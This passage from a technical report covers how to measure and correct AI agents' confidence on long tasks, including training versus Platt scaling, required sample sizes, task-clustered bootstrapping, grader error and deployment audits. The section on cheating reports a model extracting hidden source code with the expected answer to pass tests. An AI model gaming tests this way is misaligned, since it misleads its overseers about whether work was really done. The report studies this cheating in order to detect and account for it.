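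Other results are more positive, like those for the tool-using agents trained in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two models improved their calibration and discrimination on questions with new subjects and answer formats. The improvements transferred less consistently between two ways of expressing confidence, stating a number and making a comparison, but training on both helped. Judging an unfinished run also differs from judging a finished answer, so a model trained on one may need training on the other.

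Newer methods ask the model to assess more than its final answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same correctness and Brier reward as RLCR but also has the model rate its reasoning. *DualStake* (2026) adds a confidence estimate at every step of a web-research agent's search, because earlier methods mostly asked for one only after the answer.

Task length is the biggest gap in this evidence. RLCR's tests used single answers, and Hathidara's ALFWorld agents had the same 30-step limit in training and testing. Neither study can show whether an agent trained on short tasks would lower its estimates enough on long ones.

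### What training and recalibration each recover

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with methods that estimate confidence after the model has answered. The probe and the classifier in the table scored answers from the model trained only for correctness, and both were trained on that model's answers to the training questions.

| Source of the estimate | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
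|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model trained for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probe on its activations | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier with 7 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Confidence stated by the RLCR model | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the new question sets, RLCR's calibration error was only slightly lower than the classifier's, but its ranking was clearly better. RLCR also doesn't require running a second large model.

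When only the level of the estimates needs correcting, Platt scaling takes much less data and computation than training. It needs only about a hundred outcomes, while each of Hathidara's versions needed 2,880 runs and about eight hours on one high-end GPU. Platt scaling left an ECE of 0.006 in the ALFWorld experiment in *Calibration Is Not Control*, and Hathidara's training left one of 0.05 to 0.12, but the agents and measurements differed, so these numbers aren't directly comparable.

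Training can improve the ranking, which Platt scaling cannot, but other signals may already rank runs well. In separate experiments with recorded runs, Hathidara compared the agent's stated confidence with its token entropy, which is low when the model finds its own text predictable. The table gives the AUROC of each after removing the influence of the step number and output length:

| Environment | Stated confidence, untrained | Token entropy, untrained | Stated confidence, trained |
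|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Training greatly improved the agent's stated confidence, but on average it was no better than the untrained agent's entropy. A developer with access to token probabilities could have used that entropy without any training.

Training can also make such signals misleading. Before adjustment for step number and length, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.67 to 0.40 in TextWorld and from 0.81 to 0.43 in WebShop. After training, token entropy was lower overall and lowest on steps that led to failure. Anyone using a calibrator based on token probabilities would therefore have to refit it after training the agent.

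Training and recalibration can work together if recalibration comes last. A developer could train the agent to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, check about a hundred outcomes in the new environment, and then correct the overall level of confidence with Platt scaling. On SimpleQA, this correction could bring the RLCR model's average confidence down from about 46% to near its accuracy of 12%. An owner who uses a proprietary model usually can't change its weights and would have to rely on recalibration alone.

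## What existing test sets can show about long tasks

Recalibration requires enough checked outcomes from the setting where the owner will use the agent. These outcomes are scarce for tasks that would take a person days, because long tasks are expensive to write, run and grade. This scarcity limits how well anyone can check an agent's confidence on such tasks, whichever method produced the estimates.

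### How many tasks a check needs

Suppose an agent completes about half of all tasks of a certain length, and its owner wants a 95% interval that extends 10 percentage points either side of the measured success rate. The number of independent tasks this requires is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96.

A margin of 5 points would take four times as many.

Test sets usually have far fewer long tasks than short ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For a success rate near 50%, this narrows the margin of error on these longer tasks from about 26 percentage points to 18. As of May, only five tasks took sixteen hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. If an agent completes three of those five tasks,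 the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

Five tasks can still reveal a very large error. If the agent estimated an 80% chance of success on each task and was calibrated, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing at most one, so a result that bad would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Three successes would not be strong evidence, because a calibrated agent would do that badly or worse 26% of the time. An agent whose true success rate was 50% would complete at most one task only 19% of the time, so this check would usually miss a 30-point gap. With 31 tasks and a 5% limit on false alarms, the owner would detect that gap about 96% of the time, but a 10-point gap only about a third of the time.

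METR published results from newer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the additions include more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times are estimates and that few tasks require judgment. How much the new tasks can show about calibration depends on how many separate long ones there are and on whether someone also asks the agents for their confidence.

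Errors in the human times don't change the overconfidence gap on a given set of tasks, because the gap depends only on the agent's confidence estimates and the outcomes. But the owner could be wrong about which task lengths the gap applies to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in METR's human times widened the intervals around agents' time horizons by 14%. An error as large as the usual difference between people, in the same direction on every task, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37 hours.

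Shorter tasks are a poor substitute for long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Finding the same calibration on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks therefore wouldn't show that length doesn't matter, because tasks ten times longer again, at five hours, would be much harder.

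Joining short tasks together doesn't solve the problem either. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A chain of simple additions, like the one Sinha and colleagues used, can show how the number of steps affects an agent, but not how well the agent judges its progress on work like debugging such a system.

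### Repeated runs of the same task

METR runs each agent six times on every task, so five tasks give 30 runs. Runs of the same task are not independent, because they share whatever makes that task easy or hard for the agent. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

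Suppose that long tasks divide in the same way, and that the agent has a 50% chance on every attempt at a task with mixed results. With k tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

(0.167 + 0.083 ÷ m) ÷ k.

The variance between tasks is 0.167, and extra runs of the same tasks can't reduce it. The average variance between runs of one task is 0.083.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the success rate |
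|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22 points |
| 5 | 6 | 19 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 18 points |
| 30 | 1 | 9 points |

Thirty runs on five tasks are only slightly better than five runs, while thirty runs on thirty tasks cut the error by more than half. Measuring within-task AUROC still requires repeated runs of the same task.

Researchers can account for this dependence by resampling whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap. If a test set has five tasks, they draw five at random with replacement, so some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all. They include all the runs of each task they draw, calculate the overconfidence gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval for the gap.

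For example, an agent might attempt each of five tasks six times, always estimate a 0.8 chance of success, and succeed 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0 times. Its success rate is 50%, so the gap between its estimate and its success rate is 0.30. Treating the 30 runs as independent gives an interval for the gap from 0.12 to 0.48, which would show that the agent is overconfident. Resampling by task gives −0.1 to 0.7, so the agent could be underconfident.

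The method has limits with so few tasks. If the agent succeeded in all 30 runs, every resample would have a 100% success rate and the interval would have zero width. If the owner instead treats the result as five successes on five tasks, the exact 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%. Tasks that share a codebase can also be related, and researchers should then resample whole codebases.

Cao resampled by task, which matters because the number of runs is a misleading measure of the evidence. The TerminalBench data contained three times as many runs as the SWE-bench Verified data but covered only 89 tasks, compared with 500. Counting every step makes the sample look even larger. Cao's predictor scored 235,968 partial runs from SWE-bench Verified, all from the same 500 tasks.

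### Why binned calibration error looks worse in small samples

Small samples also inflate ECE, because it averages absolute differences, so chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel. The table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent whose estimates are all close to 0.5, with its runs sorted into ten equal bins.

| Runs | Runs per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.19 |
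| 500 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.02 |

This agent is equally well calibrated on short and long tasks, but a researcher who tested it on 5,000 short tasks and 50 long ones would typically measure an ECE of 0.02 on the short tasks and 0.19 on the long ones. The difference would look like strong evidence that calibration gets worse with task length. Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide errors that cancel within a bin.

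The overconfidence gap doesn't have this bias because it keeps its sign, so chance errors average out over repeated samples. But a gap near zero doesn't prove calibration, so researchers should also report the Brier score. It needs no bins, and its average doesn't depend on the number of runs. Comparing it with the score from a constant estimate, such as the success rate on other tasks of the same length, shows whether the agent's estimates are more useful than the base rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* evaluates its success curves similarly, by applying scoring rules to data left out of the fitting.

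A researcher who needs an ECE can compare it with the ECE a calibrated agent would get on the same sample. A computer randomly marks each run as a success or failure, using the agent's estimate as the probability of success, and then calculates the ECE across all the runs. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range to expect from chance alone. An ECE of 0.19 may fall well inside that range with 50 runs but would not with 5,000.

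### Errors made by the grader

More runs don't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong in a consistent direction. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, disagreed with human experts on 5–10% of answers. The measured success rate would be off by 5 to 10 points if all the disagreements went the same way, but correct if they were evenly split. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which happened, so an overconfidence gap of less than about 10 points could come entirely from the judge.

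This affects one of the best results in their study, an ECE of 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam. If the agent answered 5% of the questions correctly, and the judge accepted all of those answers and 5% of the wrong ones, the judge would agree with the experts about 95% of the time but pass nearly 10% of the runs. A calibrator fitted to the judge's verdicts would then estimate about a 10% chance of success on average, twice the true rate, yet look well calibrated when tested against the same judge. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the low ECE doesn't rule it out.

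Random grading errors, like faulty benchmark tests, lower the measured AUROC. If half the runs succeed and the judge misgrades a random 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true AUROC of 0.80 will be measured as 0.74.

The correction for judge error described in the section on base rates would help, but it requires separate error rates for correct and incorrect work, and people have to check enough runs to measure both. Even the overall agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points after 100 checks if the true rate was 95%. The owner would also need to measure the judge's errors on long tasks, because a judge that can recognize a correct short answer may be much worse at finding a fault in two days' worth of code.

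### Successes that come from cheating

An automated test can also count cheating as a success, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
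|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures. Excluding those runs instead left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The same choice can determine whether an agent seems overconfident. Suppose an agent estimates 0.6 for each of 100 long runs. It completes 40 honestly, passes the tests in another 20 by cheating, and fails the remaining 40. If the cheating runs count as successes, the agent is perfectly calibrated. If they count as failures, its estimates are 20 points too high. If the owner leaves them out, 40 of the remaining 80 runs succeed and the estimates are 10 points too high.

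These figures measure different things. A stated confidence of 0.6 can be right if the agent expects to pass the tests by any available method. But the owner wants to know whether the work will get done, so cheating should count as failure. Counting it that way may still underestimate how often the agent would succeed if it couldn't cheat, because it might have completed some of those 20 tasks honestly. The prompt should therefore define success before the agent gives an estimate.

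Some cheating will also go undetected. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating that these checks miss is counted as a success, which makes an overconfident agent look better calibrated.

### Outcomes from agents in use

Records from everyday work could provide many more long tasks than a test set can, and those tasks would be messier. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to be able to check whether a task succeeded.

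OpenAI has published success rates for agents working for its own researchers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%. Checking calibration would also require the agents' confidence estimates from the same runs. At the October rates, a calibrated agent's average confidence would be 11 percentage points lower on the longer tasks.

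Changes over time are harder to interpret, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run models. If staff moved from an even split between these two kinds of work to 80% monitoring, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

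A calibration study of agents in use would save each estimate when the agent gives it and record the outcome later. The outcome might be whether a developer merged the code, a user accepted the result, or a person had to take over. These outcomes only approximate success, because a developer can merge faulty code, and TechRadar notes that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Checking the work again some weeks later would be safer.

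The bigger difficulty is that people check only some runs. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success for each of 1,000 runs and 800 succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. Staff inspect the 200 results that look suspicious and find 100 failures. If a researcher uses only the inspected runs, the success rate is 50% and the agent seems 30 points overconfident. If the researcher assumes that every uninspected run succeeded, the rate is 90% and the agent seems 10 points underconfident.

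A small random audit corrects this. The staff also inspect 80 of the other 800 runs, chosen at random, and find 10 failures. Each inspected run represents ten, so the estimated number of failures is 100 + 10 × 10 = 200, which gives the true success rate of 80%. This estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points.

If the owner refuses to start any task with an estimate below 0.5, an audit can't show whether those low estimates were right, because the tasks were never run. If someone steps in whenever confidence falls during a run, the outcome reflects that person's help as well as the agent's work. To check low estimates, the owner would have to let the agent work unaided on some of these tasks, choosing ones where failure would do little harm.

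### Checking a new class of tasks with 50 runs

Suppose the owner in the opening example wants to start giving the agent two-day jobs and can grade only 50 runs. The best use of those runs is to try 50 different jobs once each, chosen at random from the work the agent would really do. Running ten jobs five times each would widen the margin of error on the success rate from about 14 points to about 27, assuming the same split between easy, hard and mixed tasks as above.

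Before the runs begin, the owner should write down what counts as success, including how to treat cheating and unfinished work. The agent should give its estimate before the first step. People who haven't seen the estimates should then grade the results.

The success rate and the average overconfidence gap come first, because 50 runs can measure them well enough to be useful. Suppose the estimates are all fairly close to their average of 0.78, and 21 runs succeed:

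| Quantity | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 42% | 28% to 56% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.49 to 0.81 |

The gap is clearly above zero, so the agent is overconfident on these jobs. The AUROC is too uncertain to show whether the agent's estimates rank the jobs better than chance.

The owner can then correct the overall level with Platt scaling, fitting only the constant. This multiplies the odds of every estimate by about 0.2, which is the odds of a 42% chance divided by the odds of a 78% chance. An estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.45, but the right value could be from about 0.3 to 0.6 because the success rate is uncertain.

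These 50 runs give little evidence about whether the spread of the estimates is right, so the owner should leave it unchanged. They are also too few to fit isotonic regression, separate corrections for each kind of job, or a new calibrator with dozens of features. The corrected estimates will match the success rate on these runs almost by construction, so testing the correction requires new runs.

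The upper end of the interval for the agent's success rate on typical two-day jobs is only 56%, so an owner who requires an 80% chance of success has good reason not to leave the agent unsupervised overnight on those jobs. The data would not justify trusting the agent on the few jobs where it gives its highest estimates, or applying the same correction to two-week jobs.

The owner would have to interpret a better result more cautiously. If 37 of the 50 runs had succeeded, the gap would be 0.04, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.16. The owner could conclude that the estimates were probably no more than 16 points too high on average, but not that an estimate of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of success.
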